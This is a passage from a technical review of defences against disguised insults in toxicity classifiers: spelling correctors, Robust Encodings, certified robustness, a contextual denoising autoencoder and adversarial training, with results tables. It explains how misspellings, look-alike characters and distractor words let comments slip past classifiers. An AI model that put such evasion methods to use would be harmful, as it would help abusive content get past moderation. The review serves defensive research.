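| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Corrector, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Corrector, background back-off | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Corrector, neutral back-off | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

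One edit per review lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by 44.5 points. The corrector with neutral back-off recovered 29.2 of those points but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points. Adversarial training barely helped, because what the classifier learned from one set of misspelled words did not carry over to others. The spell checker did better than the corrector in one case, a single keyboard typo, where accuracy was 80.0% against 78.8% with neutral back-off.

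None of these results measure toxicity detection. In the study's second task, paraphrase detection, neutral back-off lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelt names. In a comment section, it could also erase an insult, turning "you numpty" into "you a" if "numpty" is not in the vocabulary.

The simulated attacks also favoured the corrector. They never changed a word's first or last letter, so two of the three parts of each word's description stayed intact. Real users also change first letters, as in "1diot". The network's alphabet had only 66 characters, which excludes most Unicode look-alikes, so a rule-based normaliser would first have to map those to characters in the alphabet.

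### Why a more accurate corrector can be a weaker defence

The corrector with the fewest wrong words was not the best defence for BERT. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which measures how many different results an attacker can force out of the corrector. For a sentence s with n altered versions, let u be the number of different inputs that reach the classifier after correction. Sensitivity is the average of this ratio over many sentences:

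S = E[u / n]

Suppose an attacker has ten ways to misspell "idiot" (the numbers are invented). Corrector A restores eight of them and turns the other two into "idiom" and "riot". It produces three distinct words from ten misspellings, so its sensitivity is 3/10. Corrector B restores only six and turns the other four into "a", so its sensitivity is 2/10. Corrector A is more accurate, but it gives the attacker two wrong words to try instead of one. If the classifier still flags the comment with "a" in place of the insult, none of the ten misspellings evades detection with corrector B, but the two that become "idiom" and "riot" may do so with corrector A.

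Measurements on film reviews fit this account. When BERT classified the corrector's output, sensitivity was 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for background back-off and 11.3% for neutral back-off. Accuracy under attack rose as sensitivity fell, even though neutral back-off made the most word errors of the three.

With a word-level classifier under a one-edit attack, accuracy was 63.2% with pass-through and 59.6% with background back-off. With pass-through, every unfamiliar spelling becomes the same unknown token, so the attacker can produce only one outcome. The background network guesses a word, and different misspellings can produce different guesses. These comparisons support a link between sensitivity and robustness, but they cover only a few correctors on one dataset and don't show how well sensitivity predicts robustness in general.

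Whether a corrector's accuracy or its low sensitivity matters more depends on the user. An accurate corrector is more likely to catch someone who misspells an insult once and posts it, but low sensitivity matters more against someone who keeps rewriting a comment until it passes.

### Robust Encodings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, take low sensitivity much further by giving up on recovering the exact word. They group words that are easy to confuse and send every word in a group, along with its typos, to the same code. The method has five steps:

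1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words of a large English corpus.
2. List the typos of each word. A typo inserts, deletes or replaces one letter or swaps two neighbours, and leaves the first and last letters alone.
3. Link words that share a typo, and divide the linked words into clusters.
4. Replace each word with the most frequent word in its cluster. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that matches nothing becomes a blank.
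5. Train the classifier on text encoded in this way.

The clustering has to balance two aims. Stability means that a word and its typos lead to few different codes. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, so that the classifier can still tell them apart. A single cluster for the whole vocabulary would be perfectly stable and useless. For a clustering C, Jones and colleagues define

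Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Φ(C) = γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C)

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of codes that w and its typos can produce. The vector v(w) has a 1 in w's position and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the cluster that contains w. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and a higher Φ is better.

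Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "clean" with frequency 0.8 and "clown" with frequency 0.2. They share the typo "cloan", which is one letter away from each. If the words have separate codes, "cloan" gets the code for "clean", the more frequent word, so an attacker can type "cloan" in place of "clown" to have it encoded as "clean".

| | Separate codes | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Codes reachable from "clean" | 1 | 1 |
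| Codes reachable from "clown" | 2 | 1 |
| Stab | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Fid | 0 | −0.32 |
| Φ with γ = 0.3 | −0.84 | −0.80 |

With γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues chose, merging "clown" and "clean" scores higher than keeping them separate. Above about 0.38, keeping them separate would score higher. Both words are encoded as "clean", so the classifier receives "you clown" as "you clean". Because it trains on encoded text, it can learn that "you clean" is sometimes an insult, but it can no longer distinguish the insult from the compliment.

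In a large vocabulary, links between words that share a typo form chains. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but both share one with "abet" ("aet" and "abot"). One version of the method puts all the words in such a chain into a single cluster, which maximises stability. The other version, agglomerative clustering, starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ the most, until no merger raises it. This version can keep "at" and "about" apart, which leaves the rare word "abet" less well protected.

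Jones and colleagues tested both versions on six language tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and inference, but not toxicity. The attacker could put one typo in every word of a sentence. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million variants under these rules. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| System | Clean text | Search for a successful attack | Every allowed typo |
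|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| BERT with whole chains as clusters | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The last column counts a sentence as correct only if the classifier is right on every allowed variant. The first three systems have too many variants to check, so the researchers could only search for one that the classifier misclassifies. A better search might have found more errors. Robust Encodings maps millions of variants to a few encoded sentences, so a program can run the classifier on each encoded sentence. With agglomerative clusters, all variants had the same encoding for 66% of film reviews.

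This protection lowers accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points, a large loss for comment moderation. The loss falls to 4.8 points if the attacker may only scramble inner letters. The clusters then consist of words with the same first letter, last letter and set of middle letters, which is the same information that Sakaguchi and colleagues gave their network. Accuracy was 81.4% both on clean text and under every possible scrambling, because scrambling never changes a word's code.

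### Guarantees against a bounded number of edits

The last column of that table is a guarantee, while the search results only show that one attack failed. Stated generally, a classifier f has a guarantee for a text x within r edits if

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ that is at most r edits from x.

The number r, called the certified radius, can differ from text to text. The guarantee covers every disguise within r edits, including those nobody has thought of yet. The guaranteed answer can still be wrong, so a classifier that misses an insult may also be guaranteed to miss every variant of it within r edits.

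*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains such guarantees by deleting parts of the input at random. The software makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, classifies what remains, and takes the majority answer. The classifier is also trained on shortened inputs so that it can handle the gaps. Although the method only deletes, it also covers insertions and replacements, because if an attacker changes r words and a copy happens to lose all of them, the original and the disguised text leave the same remainder.

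A copy loses r particular words with probability pʳ. At most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can therefore change when an attacker replaces r words. In the worst case, the leading answer loses that share and the runner-up gains it. If the leader has a share a of the votes and the runner-up a share b, the leader stays ahead as long as

pʳ ≥ (2 + b − a) / 2

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) prove this bound for text under any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 96% to 4%, the right-hand side is 0.54. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the certified radius is five words. The vote is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which was 95% in their tests. They classified 1,000 shortened copies for each prediction and another 4,000 for each certificate, whereas an ordinary classifier runs once.

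The method lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points on news, film reviews and spam. The median certified radius ranged from two words on short news items and film reviews to eight on long news articles. The tests counted edits in whole words, so "1d!0t" counts as one edit however many characters differ, while "I d i o t" counts as five (one replacement and four insertions) and would exceed a radius of two.

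Toxic comments are a poor fit for this method. At p = 0.9, nine in ten copies of "you are an idiot" lack the word "idiot", so the classifier could flag the comment only by labeling the remaining fragments toxic. A guarantee covering any one-word edit would also require it to label "you are an angel" toxic. The same difficulty may explain why CERT-ED lost the most clean accuracy on film reviews, where a single word can decide the label.

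A successor, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, deletes more from long texts than from short ones. For a text of n words, the deletion rate is

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is set so that a text of average length gets that minimum. If p₀ is 0.9 and the average length is 230 words, k is 23, and a text of 460 words loses 95% of its words. The average certified radius grew by more than 50% over earlier methods, with a drop in clean accuracy of no more than 2 points compared with them. The gains were largest on long texts. Short texts keep the minimum rate, so the change offers little to comment moderation.

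*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a method that measures changes to a text in single-character edits and needs no random sampling. It calculates an upper limit G on how much one edit can change the gap between the classifier's top two scores. If the gap is g, the classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change under up to g/G edits, rounded down. For example, a gap of 2.5 and a limit of 1 would guarantee the answer against two edits. The calculation needs only one run of the classifier, but works only for a particular kind of convolutional network. On a news-topic dataset, the classifier's answer was both correct and guaranteed for 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two.

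None of these four studies includes toxic text. RS-Del was a defence for malware detectors, and the other three used news, reviews and spam.

### When the disguise is a real word

A corrector that processes each word in isolation always gives the same output for the same word, so it can't reliably handle "duck", which may mean the bird or disguise a profanity. If 50 of 1,000 comments containing "duck" use it as a disguise, a corrector that leaves the word alone misses all 50, while one that always restores the profanity wrongly changes the other 950.

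Many correctors skip misspellings that happen to be real words. *Normalizing Text using Language Modelling based on Phonetics and String Similarity* (Doshi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of a system for cleaning up informal messages. The faster version corrects only words that are missing from its dictionary, so it overlooks "wit" typed for "with", while the slower one examines every word.

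Robust Encodings can protect against some real-word disguises, because a cluster may contain both the disguise and the word it replaces. "Clown" and "crown" are one letter apart, and if they share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input. The method doesn't protect against "duck" as a disguise for a profanity, because the first letter changes. Allowing such changes could put both words in one cluster, and the classifier would then treat every use of "duck" as a possible insult.

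The semi-character network uses neighbouring words, but they don't always show which word was meant. When "place" loses its "l", it becomes "pace", and "at the right pace" is as natural as "at the right place". The neighbours of "duck" are usually more helpful, since "duck off" rarely refers to the bird. To use that evidence, a corrector has to be trained on sentences in which a correctly spelt word is the wrong one.

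## The contextual denoising autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to recover an original from a deliberately corrupted copy. Kurita and colleagues trained one, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder, on running text in which a program had disguised most of the words, so that the network would learn to use a word's neighbours as well as its letters. It gives the classifier the vectors it computes while predicting each original word, instead of the repaired text that the correctors in the previous section produce.

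The researchers tested the autoencoder, BERT and adversarial training on the same disguised comments, separately and in combination.

### Disguising the test comments

Many published attacks on text classifiers use the classifier's weights or raw scores to decide which word to change. Ordinary users rarely have access to either, so Kurita and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only public data, in this case the labelled comments of Civil Comments. They used logistic regression to find the toxic words in it. This model adds up one coefficient per word:

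ŷ = σ(b + Σ β(w) · n(w))

Here n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the comment, and b is a constant. A word with a positive β(w) raises the toxicity score. The 50,000 words with the largest positive coefficients formed the toxic lexicon. "Idiot" ranks first, "clown" 66th, "silly" 67th and "daft" 79th.

Much of the 50,000-word lexicon must consist of words only weakly linked to toxicity, since English does not have that many insults. In the paper's printed examples, the program alters "whose", "needs" and "nothing". The test comments therefore contain more altered words than a comment in which a user disguises a single insult. The lexicon also lacks at least one obvious swear word, which the program left unaltered.

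For each lexicon word in a comment, the program chose one of three operations at random:

- Scrambling keeps the first and last letters, cuts the rest into groups of three and shuffles each group. "Needs" becomes "nedes".
- Look-alike substitution replaces each character with a probability of 20%, using a handmade table.
- Near-neighbour replacement puts in the most similar other entry from a vocabulary that evidently includes misspellings. "Deleted" becomes "ddeleted", and "professor" becomes "predessor".

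As printed, the third rule applies only when the edit distance, divided by the length of the longer word, is above 0.75. That would exclude both examples, whose relative distances are 0.13 and 0.22, so the threshold is probably meant for similarity.

The operations often leave a word unchanged. Look-alike substitution leaves a five-letter word intact 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and shuffling the three inner letters of "idiot" produces the original order one time in six.

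The second half of the attack adds distractors. The program splits the comment at a random point, finds the longest run of non-lexicon words that starts in each part, and repeats those runs. In the example below, only "daft" and "clown" are in the lexicon, and [ο] is a Greek omicron.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | read the guide again you daft clown |
| Disguised spelling | read the guide again you dfat cl[ο]wn |
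| Distractors added | read the guide read the guide again you dfat cl[ο]wn again you |

In the reader check mentioned earlier, each person rated 80 comments and never saw both versions of the same one. Each version received two ratings, and the original had the higher average for 14% of the comments. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired ratings, showed no significant difference at the 1% level. The test could have missed a modest effect, because that level is strict and half of the comments had not been labelled toxic, so they had little toxicity to lose. But if the disguises had made most of the insults unreadable, the original would have had the higher rating far more often.

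### Training the autoencoder

The training data came from a random part of the UMBC WebBase corpus, a large collection of web pages, and from Civil Comments. The researchers removed every comment that also appears in Jigsaw 2018, which they needed for testing. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Disguise 70% of the words with the three operations above, and mask words at random with a probability of 10%.
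2. Turn each word into a vector with a character CNN (convolutional neural network).
3. Pass the vectors through a Transformer, which combines information from the whole passage.
4. Predict the original word at every position, and adjust the network to make the right word more probable.

The character CNN comes from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. It slides small filters along the letters of a word. Each filter responds to a particular short sequence, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response. Filters three letters wide find "idi", "dio" and "iot" in "idiot". Two of these survive in "idiiot", but none survives in the scrambled "idoit". Single-letter filters still respond to the same letters, but the network has to learn from examples that "idoit" and "idiot" are the same word.

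The Transformer has six layers and represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers. In each layer, four attention heads compute weighted mixtures of the vectors in the passage, which the layer uses to update each vector. Learned position embeddings supply the word order. The letters of masked words are hidden, so the network has to predict these words from their neighbours alone. Many of the neighbours are disguised too, which prepares the network for comments with several altered words.

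Kurita and colleagues describe the training objective in words. In symbols, if x₁, …, x_T are the original words and x̃₁, …, x̃_T the corrupted ones, a standard way to write it is

L = −E[ Σ log p(xₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃_T) ]

The sum runs over the positions t, and E is the average over training passages and random disguises. Giving the right word a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The probability of a word w comes from comparing the Transformer's output zₜ with a vector e(w) for each word in the vocabulary V:

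p(w | x̃₁, …, x̃_T) = exp(zₜ · e(w)) / Σ exp(zₜ · e(v)), summed over all v in V

Text from the web contains so many different words that this calculation takes a lot of memory and computation. With a million words, a table of output vectors would hold 128 million numbers. The researchers used CNN-softmax, which computes e(w) from the letters of w instead of storing it. They also estimated the sum in the denominator from a sample of words.

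### How context settles "duck"

The correct prediction for "duck" depends on two things: which words fit the sentence, and how likely each of them is to appear as "duck". If c is the rest of the passage and the disguise of a word depends only on that word, then

p(w | x̃ₜ, c) ∝ p(w | c) · p(x̃ₜ | w)

The first factor measures how well w fits the context, and the second measures how likely w is to be spelled as observed. The numbers below are invented.

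| Sentence | Original word | Fit with context | Chance of the spelling "duck" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the duck is swimming | duck | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| the duck is swimming | profanity | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| duck off | duck | 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.000004 |
| duck off | profanity | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The spelling favours the bird by eight to one in both sentences. In the first, the context also favours the bird, and the profanity has a probability of about 0.01%. In the second, the context outweighs the spelling and raises the profanity's probability to 99.6%. Minimising L pushes the network's predictions towards the normalised product of the spelling and context factors, although the network does not calculate them separately.

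The trained autoencoder may not handle this particular word. It can learn the connection only if near-neighbour replacement turned the profanity into "duck" during training, and the profanity has many other near neighbours. The paper uses "duck" to explain why context matters, but doesn't report results for disguises that are real words.

### From word vectors to a toxicity score

After training, the autoencoder's word predictions are no longer needed. For each word in a comment, the software averages the outputs of the last four Transformer layers, which gives 128 numbers, and appends the word's FastText embedding. The rest follows the general design described at the start. The recurrent network, here an LSTM, reads the combined vectors, and the classifier pools its outputs, collectively H, in three ways and joins the results:

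h = [max(H); mean(H); attention(H)]

The first part keeps the largest value in each dimension, the second is the plain average, and the third is a weighted average with learned weights.

The researchers added the FastText embeddings because they improved the results. FastText had trained on far more text than the autoencoder, so they suspected that its embeddings contained information about meaning that the autoencoder lacked. But disguising a word changes its FastText embedding, and nothing corrects that part of the input.

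Passing vectors to the classifier avoids having to choose between "idiot" and "idiom" when both are plausible. But it loses the low sensitivity that made some correctors effective. Ten misspellings of a word can produce ten different vectors, and the defence works only if these are close enough together for the classifier to treat them alike, which isn't guaranteed.

### Results on Wikipedia comments

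In the table, "disguised" means altered spelling, and "both" means altered spelling plus distractors. The classifiers were trained and tested on Jigsaw 2018. Rows with altered training comments show results for adversarial training.

| Training comments | Test comments | BERT recall | Autoencoder recall | BERT F1 | Autoencoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.685 | 0.677 |
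| Clean | Disguised | 0.608 | 0.642 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| Disguised | Disguised | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.588 | 0.596 |
| Clean | Distractors | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| Distractors | Distractors | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.683 | 0.672 |
| Clean | Both | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| Both | Both | 0.765 | 0.733 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Both | Clean | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.653 | 0.651 |

The autoencoder helped as intended, but only slightly. It flagged 64.2% of disguised toxic comments, while BERT flagged 60.8%, so both still missed more than a third. After adversarial training, the autoencoder's lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points, or about 55 of the roughly 6,000 toxic comments in the test set. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

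The autoencoder's lead does not extend to distractors, which lowered its recall by 0.084 and BERT's by only 0.032. When the test comments contained both kinds of change, the two classifiers had nearly equal recall. The autoencoder's was 0.597, and the paper inconsistently gives BERT's as 0.597 in one table and 0.604 in two others.

Kurita and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain the difference on distractors, since BERT relies on attention throughout while the autoencoder's vectors go into an LSTM, but they leave the question open. Pooling may also contribute. If a comment grows from 8 words to 13, a single insult's share of the average falls from 1/8 to 1/13. The maximum in each dimension is less affected, because added harmless words can lower it only by changing the insult's own vector.

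Adversarial training raised recall in nearly every test, but recall alone overstates its benefit. On disguised spelling, BERT's recall rose from 0.608 to 0.697 while its F1 fell from 0.600 to 0.588. These figures imply that precision fell from about 0.59 to 0.51. The autoencoder's figures moved in the same direction. Lowering the classification threshold also tends to raise recall and reduce precision. AUC improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.922 for BERT and from 0.925 to 0.932 for the autoencoder.

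The evidence for adversarial training is stronger on comments with both kinds of change. BERT's F1 rose, its AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.940, and its recall rose by 0.161, about half of the drop the attack had caused. On clean comments, however, adversarial training lowered BERT's F1 from 0.685 to 0.653 and the autoencoder's from 0.677 to 0.651.

The F1 and AUC figures for disguised text need careful interpretation. The paper describes adding noise to the whole test set, so the program probably also altered harmless comments that contained a lexicon word. On a real platform, most harmless comments would contain no disguised words.

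### Adversarial training with five classifiers

The researchers also ran the combined attack against the word-based logistic regression and two LSTM classifiers, one using FastText embeddings and the other using ELMo. The table gives recall on Jigsaw 2018.

| Classifier | Clean comments | Both attacks, ordinary training | Both attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 |
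| FastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 |
| Autoencoder | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.733 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

The classifiers rank in the same order before and after adversarial training. Kurita and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works well only if the underlying representation is already robust.

Logistic regression gained the most, which is surprising for a model that uses no information about spelling. A likely reason is that the training and test disguises came from the same program and the same lexicon. Near-neighbour replacement has few substitutes for any word, so a misspelling in a test comment has often appeared in the training comments too. The model can then learn a coefficient for it, as it would for any other word. An attacker who used other words or misspellings would probably reduce this gain. Kurita and colleagues call the need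 to know the attacker's lexicon a major limitation of adversarial training.

### Combining BERT and the autoencoder

BERT coped better with distractors and the autoencoder with disguised spelling, so the researchers also tried an ensemble that averages the two scores:

ŷ = (ŷ_BERT + ŷ_autoencoder) / 2

In a made-up example, BERT scores a disguised insult at 0.2 and the autoencoder scores it at 0.8. The average is 0.5, which may be enough to flag the comment. The figures below are for Jigsaw 2018 comments with both kinds of change.

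| Training comments | Classifier | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | BERT | 0.604 | 0.596 | 0.901 |
| Clean | Autoencoder | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.918 |
| Clean | Ensemble | 0.725 | 0.590 | 0.921 |
| Both | BERT | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.940 |
| Both | Autoencoder | 0.733 | 0.604 | 0.932 |
| Both | Ensemble | 0.799 | 0.628 | 0.942 |

When trained on clean comments, the ensemble had recall 0.121 higher than BERT's but the lowest F1 of the three models. Its precision works out at about 0.50, compared with 0.59 for BERT and 0.60 for the autoencoder. Its AUC was only 0.003 higher than the autoencoder's. Most of the extra recall therefore came from flagging more comments, both toxic and harmless, rather than from telling the two apart more reliably.

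After adversarial training, the ensemble had the best score on all three measures, though its lead in AUC was just 0.002. Its recall of 0.799 is the highest in the paper against the combined attack on this dataset. The paper gives no result for the ensemble on clean comments. A platform could not tell from these figures whether the higher recall is worth the additional false alarms or the extra computation of running two networks.

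### Results on tweets

The researchers repeated the experiments on the tweets of OffensEval 2019, which are generally shorter than the Wikipedia comments.

| Training tweets | Test tweets | BERT recall | Autoencoder recall | BERT F1 | Autoencoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
| Clean | Disguised | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| Disguised | Disguised | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.618 | 0.629 |
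| Clean | Distractors | 0.650 | 0.708 | 0.705 | 0.672 |
| Distractors | Distractors | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Clean | Both | 0.342 | 0.388 | 0.462 | 0.479 |
| Both | Both | 0.446 | 0.596 | 0.554 | 0.547 |

Disguised spelling hurt performance more here than on Wikipedia comments and more than halved the recall of both classifiers. The autoencoder again led on disguised spelling, by 0.041 in recall. The test set has fewer than 300 offensive tweets, so this lead amounts to at most a dozen tweets.

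The widest gap between the two classifiers is in the last row, where recall is 0.596 for the autoencoder and 0.446 for BERT. Their F1 scores are almost equal because BERT flagged fewer tweets but was right more often, with a calculated precision of about 0.73 against the autoencoder's 0.51. Adversarial training helped more with disguised spelling on these tweets than on Wikipedia comments, raising both recall and F1 for each classifier.

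After adversarial training, the ensemble had a recall of 0.604, an F1 of 0.612 and an AUC of 0.827 on tweets, compared with an AUC of 0.769 for each classifier alone. This is better evidence for combining the two classifiers than the results on Wikipedia comments, although it comes from the smaller test set.

Some of the numbers are hard to explain except as chance or error. Both classifiers had higher recall on tweets with disguised spelling and distractors than on tweets with disguised spelling alone, although distractors should have made the task harder. The paper reports a recall of 0.739 for BERT on clean tweets after adversarial training and describes it as an 11.4% drop from 0.721, but a drop of that size would give 0.639.

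### What the experiments leave untested

The autoencoder was trained on the same kinds of disguise that appeared in the test. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that this training requires knowing which character changes to expect. They argue that this is less demanding than knowing the attacker's lexicon, since only a limited range of changes keeps a word readable. But the three operations leave out several common disguises, including spaces inside words and masking with asterisks. The training would also not cover look-alikes missing from the handmade table.

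By design, the network predicts one word for each word it receives, so it cannot merge the five fragments of "i d i o t" into a single word. A rule-based normaliser could join them first.

The experiments also do not isolate the benefit of context, which sets this autoencoder apart from simpler correctors, because the paper does not test a version that sees each word alone. The closest comparison is with ELMo, which has the same kind of character CNN but was not trained to undo disguises. Under the combined attack on Wikipedia comments, ELMo lost 36% of its recall and the autoencoder lost 33%. The researchers take this as a sign that character-based networks need explicit training on disguised words. But the two systems also differ in size and training text, and only the autoencoder had FastText embeddings added, so a difference of 3 percentage points is weak evidence about the cause.

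The autoencoder was small, with 6 layers and vectors of 128 numbers. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A larger denoiser might have done better, but the paper did not test one.

### Later contextual denoisers

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these results or reused the autoencoder in a later toxic-text classifier, although its code is public. The Transformer in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) processes characters directly. Networks that learn to restore disguised text from context are still rare in toxicity detection, and the two closest successors both work on Chinese text.

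Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, treated restoration as translation from disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. One recurrent network reads the whole disguised text x̃, and a second writes the restored text x one character at a time. Training minimises

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(x | x̃), where p(x | x̃) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, x̃)

The sum runs over a set D of paired texts, and the product over the characters of x. The researchers generated two million pairs for each task, half from film comments and half from their collections of toxic and normal posts. Because the output can be shorter than the input, the system can delete an inserted symbol or reassemble a character that someone has split into its parts. The restored text then goes to an ordinary classifier.

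They tested the system on 2,000 abusive posts that users themselves had disguised, a kind of evidence Kurita and colleagues did not have. Since all the posts were abusive, the share classified correctly is the recall. The table shows a convolutional classifier's results on posts with up to three altered words.

| System | Accuracy on ordinary posts | Recall on users' disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
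| No defence | 0.88 | 0.480 |
| Commercial text corrector | 0.85 | 0.485 |
| Translation | 0.87 | 0.869 |
| Translation, plus character shape and sound | 0.88 | 0.920 |

Translation nearly doubled recall and lowered accuracy on ordinary posts by only one percentage point. With a recurrent classifier, recall rose from 0.341 to 0.764, while accuracy on ordinary posts fell from 0.86 to 0.84. The commercial corrector, made for accidental errors, hardly helped.

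Li and colleagues also measured how much harder real disguises are to correct than generated ones. The word error rate is the number of edits needed to reach the correct text, divided by its length. Translation lowered this rate by 74% on program-generated disguises of abusive posts, from 0.198 to 0.051, but by only 58% on users' own disguises, from 0.292 to 0.122. Tests that use only generated disguises, as in the 2020 work on the autoencoder, may therefore overstate how well a denoiser would do on a real platform.

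Training a denoiser in another language requires pairs of original and disguised text. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* supplies neutral and toxic sentences with a disguised version of each. One of its tasks is to restore disguised neutral text. Such examples could teach a denoiser that an odd spelling does not always hide an insult.

*ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the original idea of training a network to restore text and then using what it has learned to classify text. It sorts Chinese text messages into fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless messages, so it covers unwanted content but not abuse. In the first stage of training, a language model with 9 billion parameters learned to output the disguised parts of a message, the type of each disguise, the restored text and the category. In the second stage, 90% of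 the examples required only the category, and the other 10% repeated the full task so that the model would not forget how to restore text. In use, the model reads the original message and outputs only the category.

The researchers compared this method with three others that used the same language model. The test set contained 1,000 real messages, about a quarter of them harmless. Recall here is the share of risky messages that the model did not label harmless.

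| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Average time per request (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels only | 75.8 | 79.2 | 0.67 |
| Category labels, with 20,000 more disguised examples | 80.6 | 85.1 | 0.68 |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4 | 86.2 | 1.42 |
| Learn restoration, then classify directly | 86.6 | 89.5 | 0.71 |

First training the model to restore disguised text gave the best results and took half as long as restoring every message before classifying it. Without the second stage, accuracy was 82.9%. It fell to 78.6% when the researchers also removed the restored text from training, and to 73.8% when they instead removed the location and type of each disguise. The location and type evidently helped more than the restored text. The autoencoder of Kurita and colleagues was trained to recover only the original words.

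Huang and colleagues report false alarms on 2.8% of harmless messages, tied for the lowest rate among the methods they compared at that model size. The higher recall therefore did not come from flagging more messages indiscriminately. But a 2.8% rate is only about seven messages in a test set of this size, too few to estimate the rate precisely for a service that handles millions.

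## Training the classifier on disguised text

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the comment. A developer disguises some of the training comments, keeps their labels, and trains the classifier on the disguised and clean versions together. The classifier needs no extra preprocessing step, so it runs as fast as before. Results so far are mixed. Disguised examples added nothing to Facebook's rules, but Kurita and colleagues found that they raised recall on disguised Wikipedia comments and lowered F1 on clean ones. The results depend heavily on how the developer makes the disguised examples and how many go into the training data.

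### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, θ, to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. In its strictest form, adversarial training counts the largest loss that any permitted disguise of a comment can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) ]

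In this min-max objective, f is the classifier, x is a training comment, y is its label, and B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents an attacker who always finds the most damaging disguise, and the outer minimum represents a developer who prepares for that attacker.

Suppose B(x) contains four versions of a toxic comment (the probabilities are invented).

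| Version | Probability of "toxic" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| you daft clown | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| you dafft clown | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| you daft cl0wn | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| you d4ft cl0wn | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The worst-case objective uses a loss of 1.61 for this comment. If the developer instead picks one of the three disguises at random, the average loss is 0.78, so training does less to correct the classifier's mistake on the disguise that gets past it.

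Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for realistic disguises, because there are too many variants to check. Developers therefore approximate it with a program, A, that produces one disguised version of each comment. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, add the loss on that version to the loss on the original. With a weight λ for the disguised version, the objective is

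min over θ of E[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + λ · ℓ(f(A(x); θ), y) ]

Training on randomly chosen disguises is ordinary data augmentation. Searching for disguises that fool the classifier brings training closer to the worst case, but how close depends on the quality of the search.

### Changing embeddings instead of letters

The fast gradient method (FGM) avoids the search by altering the token embeddings directly. If e is the comment's embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. FGM takes one step of length ε in that direction:

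r = ε · g / ‖g‖

The classifier then trains on both e and e + r, with the same label for each. If g is (0.3, 0.4) and ε is 1, then r is (0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises by roughly 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The software recalculates r for every batch so that the perturbation always targets the current classifier. Each calculation takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

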